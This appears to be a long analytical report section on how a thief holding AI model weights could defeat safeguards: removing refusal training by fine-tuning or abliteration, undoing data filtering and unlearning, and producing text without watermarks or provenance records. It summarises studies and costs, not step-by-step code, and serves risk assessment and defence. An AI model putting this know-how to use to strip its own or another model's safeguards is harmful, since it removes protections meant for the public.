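A false explanation is sometimes enough to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In July 2026, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, a report on its test of 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. According to the report, the models complied with 17% of requests at first and with 42% when the same requests were presented as research. Across all responses, 57% were full refusals, and another 15% began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

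The researchers asked each question once, in English, and covered only 26 of the 151 uses on their list. A persistent user would probably get more help. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds, so many of the other non-refusals may have had little practical value.

Refusal training seems to protect cyber abilities least. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They also tested closed American models with the system-level safeguards off. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, the most capable of these completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, so any refusal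 training it had did not stop it from completing most of the attack. A thief who wants a model for hacking may therefore have little reason to edit its weights to remove refusals.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Five of the seven closed models tested refused every request to write an exploit or demonstrate a software flaw, while the three open-weight models refused ten, five and zero requests. But the testers reached the closed models through the developers' services, so the refusals may have come from classifiers rather than the models themselves. The results from UK AISI / CAISI suggest that much of this protection would stay on the servers if the weights were stolen.

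### What it costs to remove refusals

Someone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, or change selected weights directly without training, a method called abliteration. Both methods were cheap on earlier open-weight models. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3 in minutes of computing time, for cents, without reducing the model's performance.

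The compute required has remained low for much larger models, although the results are less predictable. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) applied one standard procedure to 24 open-weight models, with between 0.6 billion and one trillion weights. The whole study took about 600 chip-hours, an average of 25 per model, or about three hours on a machine with eight chips. The largest models must have needed more.

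Researchers at Cracken AI, a company that wants an unrestricted model for authorised security testing, set out to remove only the cybersecurity refusals from Kimi K2, a predecessor of Kimi K3 and the largest model they worked on. Its refusal rate fell from 100% to 7% on test questions they built themselves, but only from 88% to 51% on questions from public benchmarks.

Twelve of the 24 models were highly susceptible to the procedure. Others, including Mistral Large and GLM 4.7, kept refusing no matter how strongly the researchers applied it. The type of safety training and the model's architecture best predicted how susceptible a model was, while its size was not predictive.

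A model that resists one method of removing its refusals can still be vulnerable to another, and newer models aren't always more resistant than older ones. Young tested several methods on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models, using 972 harmful prompts. After one family of edits, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After another kind of edit, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. Young gave each method the same limited search and ran the second kind of edit only once per model, so a more persistent attacker might remove more refusals.

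Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a more expensive attack in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI carried it out on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing the model. Further training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. The researchers assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but that budget also covered extra training in biology and hacking, and they don't give a separate cost for removing the refusals.

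Many users don't have to remove refusal training themselves, because they can download a model that someone else has edited. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, by searching for "abliterated", a label for models edited to remove refusals. Peter Garraghan, who founded a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. The search count isn't enough to confirm his claim, because many of the results may be versions of one popular model, and the label doesn't show how well the edit worked.

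Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark included two models that had been altered to reduce refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. A successful edit can therefore leave a model that refuses few or none of these requests. The results don't show how often such edits succeed, because both models had already been successfully altered, and a model that complies may still give incorrect answers.

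### Whether removal damages the model

In most tests, the edited models lost little knowledge. Hadetskyi and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before and after the edits, and the largest drop was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss could keep its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, the science test that Anthropic used to measure the damage done by jailbreaks.

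But choosing the right answer on a multiple-choice test is easier than writing a useful one. Dombrowski and colleagues also had a language model rate written answers to harmless trivia questions. Models whose refusals had been removed by further training typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, although their multiple-choice results had hardly changed. The loss was smaller in larger models. Removing refusals by direct editing caused no material loss.

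Young found that one widely used editing tool's quick check for damage did not reliably limit the loss of capability. A thief could therefore end up with a model that answers everything but performs worse in ways that a short test doesn't reveal. This matters less if the thief keeps the original file, because they can discard a bad edit and try again.

Removing refusals also can't give a model skills it never had. In one study that Young cites, an edit raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In tests by Wallace and colleagues, the original gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused them. The altered model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, partly because of extra training and web access. The original never refused hacking exercises, and even training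 aimed at hacking brought little improvement.

### How refusals differ by subject

Developers train models to refuse some dangerous subjects more than others. In the terrorism benchmark, models refused about 80% of requests involving explosives but only about a third of those involving edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or buying firearms. A thief asking about one of the less protected subjects would get many answers from an unaltered copy.

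Differences between developers can be just as large. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared 18 models on biological research prompts. Anthropic's models refused borderline prompts at a rate 76.6 percentage points higher than the other models. Among the 14 models from other developers, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of training from those of server-side protection, so we can't assume that a stolen Claude model would keep all of its higher refusal rate.

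Removal is uneven too. The edit that Hadetskyi and colleagues made to Kimi K2 had these effects on the public benchmark questions:

| Subject | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 88% | 51% |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 100% | 88% |
| Misinformation | 98% | 74% |
| Harassment and bullying | 88% | 74% |
| Copyright | 50% | 40% |
| Other illegal activities | 91% | 85% |

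The high figure for chemical and biological weapons is weak evidence that those refusals are hard to remove, because the researchers were trying to keep them. They report that publicly available "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2 refuse only 0% to 20% of requests in any field.

How researchers count refusals also affects the results. Hadetskyi and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot", which misses answers that evade the question without openly refusing. In a comparison that Young cites, this method scored 0.37 for agreement with human judgements, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while specially trained language models scored about 0.81. In Young's own tests, the refusal rate from phrase searches differed from an automatic judge's by 7 percentage points on average.

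### From open models to a stolen closed one

Nobody has published a test on weights stolen from a frontier developer. The claim that a thief could remove a stolen model's refusal training therefore rests mainly on experience with open-weight models and on what developers have done with their own closed models.

The simplest reason to expect that refusals can be trained out of a stolen closed model, as they can with open-weight models, is that both receive similar refusal training. The open-weight model gpt-oss is good evidence for this inference. OpenAI trained it with its latest safety methods and data, and further training still removed nearly all the refusals. It is therefore hard to argue that a closed developer's refusal training is inherently more durable than the training in open-weight models, at least for OpenAI's 2025 methods.

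Helpful-only models show that a closed model can keep its abilities without the refusals. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed o3 model to estimate what an attacker could get from it, and Anthropic used one of Mythos 5 to run the simulated influence campaigns. But these versions don't show how hard it is for a thief to remove the refusals, because a developer can make one by leaving out the harmlessness training, whereas a thief who took the public version has to undo that training.

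OpenAI's work on o4-mini, another closed model, comes closer to a case of theft because the model had already been through safety training when OpenAI trained it to comply. Wallace and colleagues gave it the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss to compare what the two models knew about biology, and the models scored similarly. OpenAI had its own training software and experienced staff, though, and a thief might have neither.

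Outsiders have also weakened refusals in closed models without having the weights. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes attacks through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. Several models from major providers scored near the maximum for harmfulness after these attacks, even though the providers moderated the services. A thief would have more control over the model than those customers had and would face no moderation.

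*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), however, reports that one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, stayed relatively safe on average after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, although the results varied widely. The fine-tuning service's logs recorded a safety evaluation, which suggests that OpenAI had built in checks that a stolen copy would not include. The experiment also used ordinary training material, so it provides little evidence about deliberate attacks.

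Architecture was one of the two best predictors of resistance in the study of 24 models, which is good evidence for the objection that it matters. Outsiders usually don't know the details of a closed model's architecture or safety training, so they can't predict whether it would resemble Kimi K2 or the models that resisted. A thief might have to try several methods, but could do so offline for as long as the hardware was available.

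Scale is a weaker objection, because the edit worked at least in part on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Size does make the work harder, since ordinary tools may not support a model that large. Dombrowski and colleagues' software could not remove the safeguards from the 405-billion-weight Llama on their eight-chip machine. They had to write a separate version for further training, and they could not carry out the direct edit at all. Someone who steals a model with an unpublished architecture would probably have to adapt more of the software, unless they also stole the developer's software.

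It is harder to assess whether closed developers train their models more thoroughly. Closed models often refuse more in tests, but classifiers may account for much of the difference. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's change from training models to refuse flatly to rewarding them for giving as much help as they safely can, with cautions or safer alternatives. An edit that only stops a model from refusing might leave this behaviour partly intact, so the thief would get answers that lack the dangerous details. This is a plausible reason to expect more resistance from newer closed models, but it is conjecture. Further training that rewards detailed answers to harmful requests could also weaken this behaviour.

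## Filtered training data and unlearning

A thief who removes a model's refusals can get at whatever the model learned in training. Some developers try to keep dangerous subjects out of the model, either by filtering the training data or by training the finished model further to remove what it learned about them, which is called unlearning. In experiments on fairly small models, filtering has usually withstood further training better than unlearning, though enough training can undo either.

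### Absent, suppressed and hard to relearn

Knowledge is absent from a model if the weights don't encode it, usually because the training data didn't cover the subject. It is suppressed if the weights still encode it but later training keeps it out of the answers. A model could fail a virology test for either reason, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Further training can show whether a model lacks knowledge or only suppresses it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on filtered data with models treated by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Both kinds did poorly on questions related to biological weapons. The researchers then trained them on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which don't teach the subject. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their ability to answer, while the filtered models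 did not improve. The articles couldn't have supplied the missing facts, so the circuit-broken models must have still had them.

Suppressing a model's abilities is a weak defence against a thief, who only has to undo a small change. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities without removing them, and that a little more training restores them.

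If a stolen model lacks some knowledge, the thief has to teach it, and the texts and computing time required depend on how readily the model learns the subject. Knowledge is hard to relearn if the model needs an unusually large amount of further training to acquire it. A developer can't assume that absent knowledge is also hard to relearn, because a model that knows nothing about a subject can still pick it up from a few papers. Both the absence of knowledge and the difficulty of relearning it can outlast some tampering, because the thief still has to teach the model something.

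### How a filter works

O'Brien and colleagues made a blocklist by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects close to biological weapons. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the study. A simple program then searched more than 400 million training documents for these terms. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.

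Word searches take little computation but are imprecise. For example, advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens might contain blocked terms. In the full design, a small language model called ModernBERT processes every document with two or more blocked terms and estimates the probability that it covers the unwanted subject. The software removes documents whose probability is above a set threshold. The researchers had trained ModernBERT on 198,184 labelled documents. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and ModernBERT used less than 1% as much computation as training the main language model.

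For most of the data, the researchers skipped this second stage and removed every document with two or more blocked terms, 8.42% of the total. They used ModernBERT only in the "weak" version of the filter, for the last part of training, which used a smaller amount of higher-quality text. The weak version removed 4.96% of the documents in that part, while the "strong" version, which relied on the blocklist throughout, removed 9.36%.

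Errors are hard to avoid when filtering so many documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering can be expensive, remove the wrong material and lower the quality of the remaining data. Filtering can also miss material that affects what the model learns. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short quotations in some of its English training documents.

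### What filtering achieved in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers used unfiltered data for one model and filtered versions of it for the others, and kept everything else the same so that they could attribute differences in the results to the filtering.

*Deep Ignorance* measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to cover harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The paper therefore also used a subset of 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

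On this last version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the 868 questions, though circuit breaking reduced scores further. The unfiltered model didn't know much, since the researchers had trained it only until it reached 50% on the original test. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a model from gaining a modest amount of knowledge, which is easier than keeping a frontier model ignorant.

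Filtering had little effect on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The paper reports no loss of unrelated ability, but EleutherAI mentions that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the protection would last by training the models on 305 million tokens of documents related to biological threats. The training ran for 10,000 steps, adjusting the weights after each small batch of text. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training. The researchers conclude that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the best alternatives.

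The filtered models did learn some of the subject during the attack. EleutherAI therefore describes them as tamper-resistant rather than robust, and doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good material. But the test was demanding in one respect, because the attack used the same kind of papers that experts had drawn the exam questions from.

The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, not much more than the 25 that Hadetskyi and colleagues needed on average to edit a model's refusals. Computing time is therefore a minor obstacle for a model of this size. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

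O'Brien and colleagues expect good training texts to be harder to obtain. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to develop, and they think that collecting material for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. They add that nobody knows how the effort put into collecting material affects the attack's success. This is the weakest part of their case, because they tested the amount of text, not the difficulty of finding it.

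### Larger models and finer filters

Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trained models in pairs, one on the full data and one on data from which a classifier had removed harmful documents, and measured the effect of filtering as the difference between their test scores. It drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Anthropic employees checked samples of the flagged documents and found that the classifier had identified them correctly. Rathi and Radford cite this experiment and *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering whole documents is highly effective against such capabilities.

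Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford tried removing individual tokens rather than whole documents. A long article may contain only one dangerous paragraph, and a token filter can remove it without losing the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse than the unfiltered model in subjects outside biology and medicine.

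The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model knew before any tampering, not how much more effort a thief would need. When Rathi and Radford trained the largest models on medical papers, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with unlearning to catch up with an unfiltered one. A document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

They also tested whether a model must know about a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The document-filtered model often refused both kinds. A developer could therefore combine token filtering with refusal training, although a thief could still easily remove the refusals.

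The largest published test of how well filtering withstands tampering still appears to be the one on models with 6.9 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights is about 145 times as large. Rathi and Radford found that filtering leaves a larger gap in knowledge as models grow, but also that larger models need less further training to close the gap, as a share of their original training. Nobody has shown which trend would matter more in a frontier model.

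OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, a larger model, and also tested the model by attacking it. EleutherAI cites the gpt-oss model card as an example of a company reporting that it filtered data for safety. Despite the filtering, Wallace and colleagues at the company used extra training and web access to raise the model's score on questions about biological threats above the human expert baseline. They had no matching unfiltered model for comparison, so we can't tell how much worse filtering made the answers.

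### Unlearning and simulated attacks

An unlearning method starts with a trained model and two collections of text. The forget set represents the unwanted subject, and the retain set represents what the model should still be able to do. Most methods then adjust the weights, θ, to make this sum as small as possible:

L_forget(θ) + λ·L_retain(θ).

L_forget is a penalty for doing well on the forget set, L_retain is a penalty for doing badly on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting those texts. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal states toward random values when it processes those texts.

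Some methods also prepare the model for an attack during this training. They replace the first penalty with L_forget(A(θ)), where A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, so that the model learns to do badly on the forget set even after tampering. A related method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal states instead of its weights while training it to keep the unwanted knowledge suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues combined this method with circuit breaking.

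These methods have done poorly when other researchers attacked them. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer have consistently undone existing techniques. They left out one prominent method, TAR, because it was expensive and difficult to use. Two earlier studies they cite found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

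Unlearning may seem more effective than it is when a model is tested only before tampering. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the RMU model was initially much worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text, but it improved almost immediately when they began training it on medical papers. A developer who relied on the initial comparison would have chosen the model whose medical knowledge was easiest to restore.

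Li and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. The usual calculation depends on what the model does with its current weights, while an attacker cares how quickly fine-tuning will change those weights so that the model relearns the forbidden subject. Fine-tuning calculates a gradient, the set of small changes to the weights that would most improve the model's performance on the new text. Li and colleagues show that two models can give identical answers but have very different gradients, so one can learn the forbidden subject much faster than the other.

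### Making a subject harder to learn

In September 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a method to shrink the relevant part of the gradient. They briefly train a copy of the model on forbidden material to see which internal units become more active, then discard the copy. They push those units in the original model into a range where training barely affects them. At the same time, they suppress forbidden answers and train the model to keep its ordinary abilities.

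The test of the method used a model with seven billion weights that already contained knowledge of the subjects. After 125 steps of an attack, the undefended model answered 65.36% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly, while the protected model answered 34.13%. RMU was almost as effective, limiting the score to 34.83%. On cybersecurity questions, the undefended model scored 43.83% and the protected one 30.23%, compared with 31.08% for the best competing method.

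These results probably overstate how durable the protection is. The attack lasted 150 steps, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, and made smaller adjustments at each step. RMU's good score also suggests the attack was mild, since RMU was much easier to undo in the experiment by Rathi and Radford.

In another test, Li and colleagues used facts about authors that the models had never learned. They built the defence with one set of facts and attacked it with a different set about the same authors. The method helped somewhat on most of the six models but not on the largest, Qwen3.5-9B. After five passes through the attack material, the protected version scored 92.85 out of 100 for reproducing the facts, slightly above the undefended version's 90.92. When the defence and the attack used the same facts, the protected version scored only 45.08. The defence therefore worked on this model only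 if the researchers had the attacker's material in advance, which a developer normally wouldn't.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to protect their filtered models by also training them on false information about biological threats. At best, this slightly slowed later learning, and it often raised the models' scores on the threat questions before any attack. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the test.

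A more promising approach is to suppress a model's knowledge of a subject during its original training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) first filtered out the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it then took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

They then trained each finished model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

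| Protection | Tokens needed, model with 113 million weights | Tokens needed, model with about 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering, with reverse steps during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

With the reverse steps, the larger model took about 20 times as long to catch up as it did with filtering alone. The reverse steps also helped more in larger models, whereas document filtering became slightly easier to undo. If both trends continued, reverse steps might protect a frontier model much more than a better filter would. But Glarou and Jaggi trained no model with more than about a billion weights, and they warn that their results may not extend to larger models or truly dangerous subjects.

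Even the best-protected model caught up after further training on text equal to 0.01% of its original training data. The filtered model did so after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a book. This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models were still behind after 305 million tokens.

*DETER* measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. The unfiltered model in *DETER* was also much smaller than theirs and was trained on less than a twentieth as much text, so it probably had less medical knowledge and was easier to catch up with. Even so, *DETER*'s results are a good reason not to treat 305 million tokens as a general measure of how much training a filter can withstand.

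### Supplying or rebuilding what is missing

A thief can also give the model a document to read, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but when given them, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail many questions even when it was given the abstract, but a thief can undo circuit breaking. None of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

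O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for an expert than for a beginner, who may need the model to choose the right papers and explain them. But the test doesn't show that a filtered model could do that. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had read the abstract, so the models only had to find the answer in a short text. Using several papers to work out why an experiment failed would be much harder, and a model without background knowledge might do it badly.

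The thief could instead retrain the model on published research. Both *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* used mostly scientific papers, which a thief able to break into a data centre could probably collect. Training a model with a trillion weights on the same number of tokens would take about 145 times as much computing as the model in *Deep Ignorance* needed, or around 5,000 chip-hours. Many large models would need less because they use only some of their weights for each token. Five thousand chip-hours is a small expense for a state but a substantial one for an individual, who would also need the skill to train so large a model.

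Filtering is therefore more useful against people who receive a stolen copy and run it unmodified than against the original thief. That benefit disappears if the thief restores the missing knowledge before passing the model on, but a thief who wants the model for programming or espionage has no reason to do so.

A capable model might also use related material to work out what the filter removed. The best evidence for this comes from biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than prose. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering has been the usual safeguard for these models. The developers of Evo 2, for example, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

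*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that excluding viruses from Evo 2's training data did not remove the related abilities. Without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, a simple detector on its internal states could predict the effects of mutations and how virulent a virus was. Its predictions were about as good as those from a model trained without filtering. Evo 2 had apparently learned enough from other genomes for its internal states to contain useful information about the excluded viruses.

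This may be less of a problem for language models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents. A model that has never read the result can't easily deduce which of several laboratory methods worked. Filtering seems to work less well for general tendencies. Two studies they discuss removed toxic or other harmful text from the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. One proposed explanation is that a model needs some familiarity with harmful behaviour to resist it.

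Nobody has tested whether a strong reasoning model could reconstruct missing biology from general science. The models in *Deep Ignorance* weren't trained to follow instructions and answered short questions, so they couldn't have shown this ability. Frontier models are much better at reasoning, so filtering may be less effective for them than results from small models suggest.

### Medicine, defence and separate storage

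Much of the knowledge a filter removes is useful to people developing vaccines or preparing for outbreaks. In most tests so far, filtering hasn't harmed unrelated abilities, but this finding depends on what counts as unrelated. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because those subjects overlapped too much with the threat questions. Their results therefore don't show how much worse the model became for a virologist.

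*DETER* gives a rough idea of how much removing medical knowledge damages neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi scored models by how little probability they assigned to the correct answers to exam questions, so a higher score is worse. In the models with about a billion weights, document filtering raised the score by 1.27 in medicine, 0.44 in biology and 0.03 in general subjects. The increase in biology was thus about a third of that in medicine. With reverse steps, the increases were 4.09, 0.59 and 0.16, so the damage was more concentrated on medicine.

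A developer could still give legitimate users the missing knowledge by keeping it in a separate database. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtered models can use information in a prompt, so a company could give only trusted customers access to such a database. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database, but they could also supply missing papers in the prompt and could try to assemble a similar database.

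Another approach is to store dangerous knowledge in a separable part of the model. Gradient routing does this by letting dangerous documents change only a designated set of weights, which the developer can later remove. Rathi and Radford note that this could, in principle, make labelling errors less harmful. If the designated weights already handle the subject, they may also absorb knowledge from dangerous documents that nobody labelled.

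This helps against theft only if the thief can't get the removed part. A developer that deletes that part can't sell vetted biologists access to the full model, and one that keeps the full model running for them risks having it stolen.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. A developer could remove most virology from the training data and still have a useful general model. But finding a flaw in a program requires a good understanding of programs, and a filter strict enough to keep a model from finding flaws might also ruin it for ordinary programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

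### What developers disclose about filtering

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found several developers that mentioned such filtering in 2025, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how they had found it, how much there was or how they had measured the effect. EleutherAI thinks companies keep their training methods private partly because of competition and partly because they fear copyright lawsuits.

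This makes it hard to predict what a thief would get. Two closed models may refuse the same questions through their developers' services, one because it lacks the knowledge and the other because a classifier blocks the request. Only the second model's weights would give a thief that knowledge, but outsiders usually can't tell in advance which model is which.

Anthropic uses broad biology classifiers on Fable 5 and plans to offer selected researchers a version without them. This is some indirect evidence that the weights contain advanced biological ability that Anthropic considers worth restricting. Anthropic may still have filtered the most dangerous documents out of the training data, but it evidently didn't rely on filtering alone. Mythos 5's results on the Firefox test leave little doubt that the weights also contain cybersecurity ability.

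Developers of closed models also have practical reasons to prefer classifiers to data filtering. They can add a classifier within days and lift it for customers they trust, but they have to filter the data before months of expensive training begin. If testing reveals a dangerous ability only after that training, filtering the data properly would mean restarting the training. The developer can still apply unlearning to the finished model, but that method has held up worst when someone else has the weights.

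## Watermarks and provenance marks

The safeguards discussed so far limit what a model will do or who can use it. A watermark instead labels the output with a hidden statistical pattern, so that someone with the right software can later recognise that a machine wrote the text. Providers can also attach provenance metadata, a signed record of where a file came from, but neither measure prevents anyone from getting a harmful answer.

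### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the method on which much later work builds. The mark enters just before sampling, the step in which software picks the next token from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. At that point the model has given every token a score, and watermarking software does three things:

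1. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random-number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.

The split changes from word to word, but anyone with the key can reproduce it from the text.

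Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. If half the vocabulary is green and many tokens fit equally well, the software draws a green one about 88% of the time. The mark has much less effect when only one token fits. If a model gives "Obama" a 99% chance of following "Barack" and "Obama" is on the red list, its chance falls only to about 93%, so the sentence usually still makes sense.

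The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It reproduces each split, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text in tokens. An unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A marked text with 130 green tokens has a z of about 4.2. A text from an unmarked copy of the same model might have 101, which gives a z of about 0.1, so the test can't distinguish it from human writing.

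Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which an unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. Their marked 200-token passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, for a z of about 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were predictable passages, such as text the model had memorised. Code is also hard to mark because the first few characters of a line often determine the rest.

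Light editing doesn't remove the mark from a long text. In a stricter version of the method, which bans red tokens altogether, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens can turn at most 400 of them red, which still leaves a z-score of about 6.3. False alarms are harder to rule out than the formula suggests. If a human text keeps repeating a phrase with many green tokens, the detector can flag it by mistake unless it counts each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that the z-score is imprecise and that detectors using it flag more unmarked text than expected.

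The formula is nonetheless still in use. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) describes most detectors as using the green and red lists or something similar, and *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) applies the same z-score to models that also process images.

### Why a stolen copy leaves no mark

The software splits the vocabulary after the model has calculated its scores, so the weights contain no trace of the key or the lists. This also holds for SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google tested on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) states that SynthID-Text changes only the sampling procedure and does not affect training.

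Someone who runs stolen weights with ordinary software therefore gets unmarked text without removing anything. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that the same is true of published weights, because whoever controls the sampling can switch the mark off. A thief who also copied the watermarking software could choose not to run it. If the stolen files included the secret key, the thief could even put the developer's mark on text that the developer's own service would have refused to write.

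Provenance metadata also comes from the server. The main standard is C2PA, which an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity maintains and the public sees as "Content Credentials". The provider's software writes a record of how a file was made, adds a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. A self-hosted model produces no such record, and the thief can't forge the provider's signature without the signing key.

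Losing the metadata makes little difference to someone who wants to deceive, because metadata was already easy to remove. A screenshot of a signed picture doesn't include it, and neither does text copied out of a signed document. Metadata is most useful to honest publishers who want to prove where a file came from.

### Who marks text

In May 2024, Google announced that it was bringing text watermarking to its products (Google DeepMind, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, 2024). In August 2026, Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text to meet new European rules, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026).

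About 190 companies and organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling by the end of July, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). The code also covers pictures, sound and video, as well as companies that only publish AI-generated material, so the number of signatories doesn't show how many language models have a text watermark.

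Some public labels depend on these marks. Meta labels posts on Facebook and Instagram when it detects industry-standard signals or when users disclose that they used AI. A post written with a stolen copy would carry no such signal, so Meta would depend on the author to disclose the use of AI.

### Marks trained into the weights

A developer can also train a model to favour green tokens by itself, so that a stolen copy would mark its text without any special software. Gu, Li and colleagues trained models to do this by distillation in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). The teacher was Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with watermarking software attached. The student started as a copy of the same model and was trained for 5,000 steps to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's marked ones. In a second version, the student was trained on 640,000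 marked texts instead.

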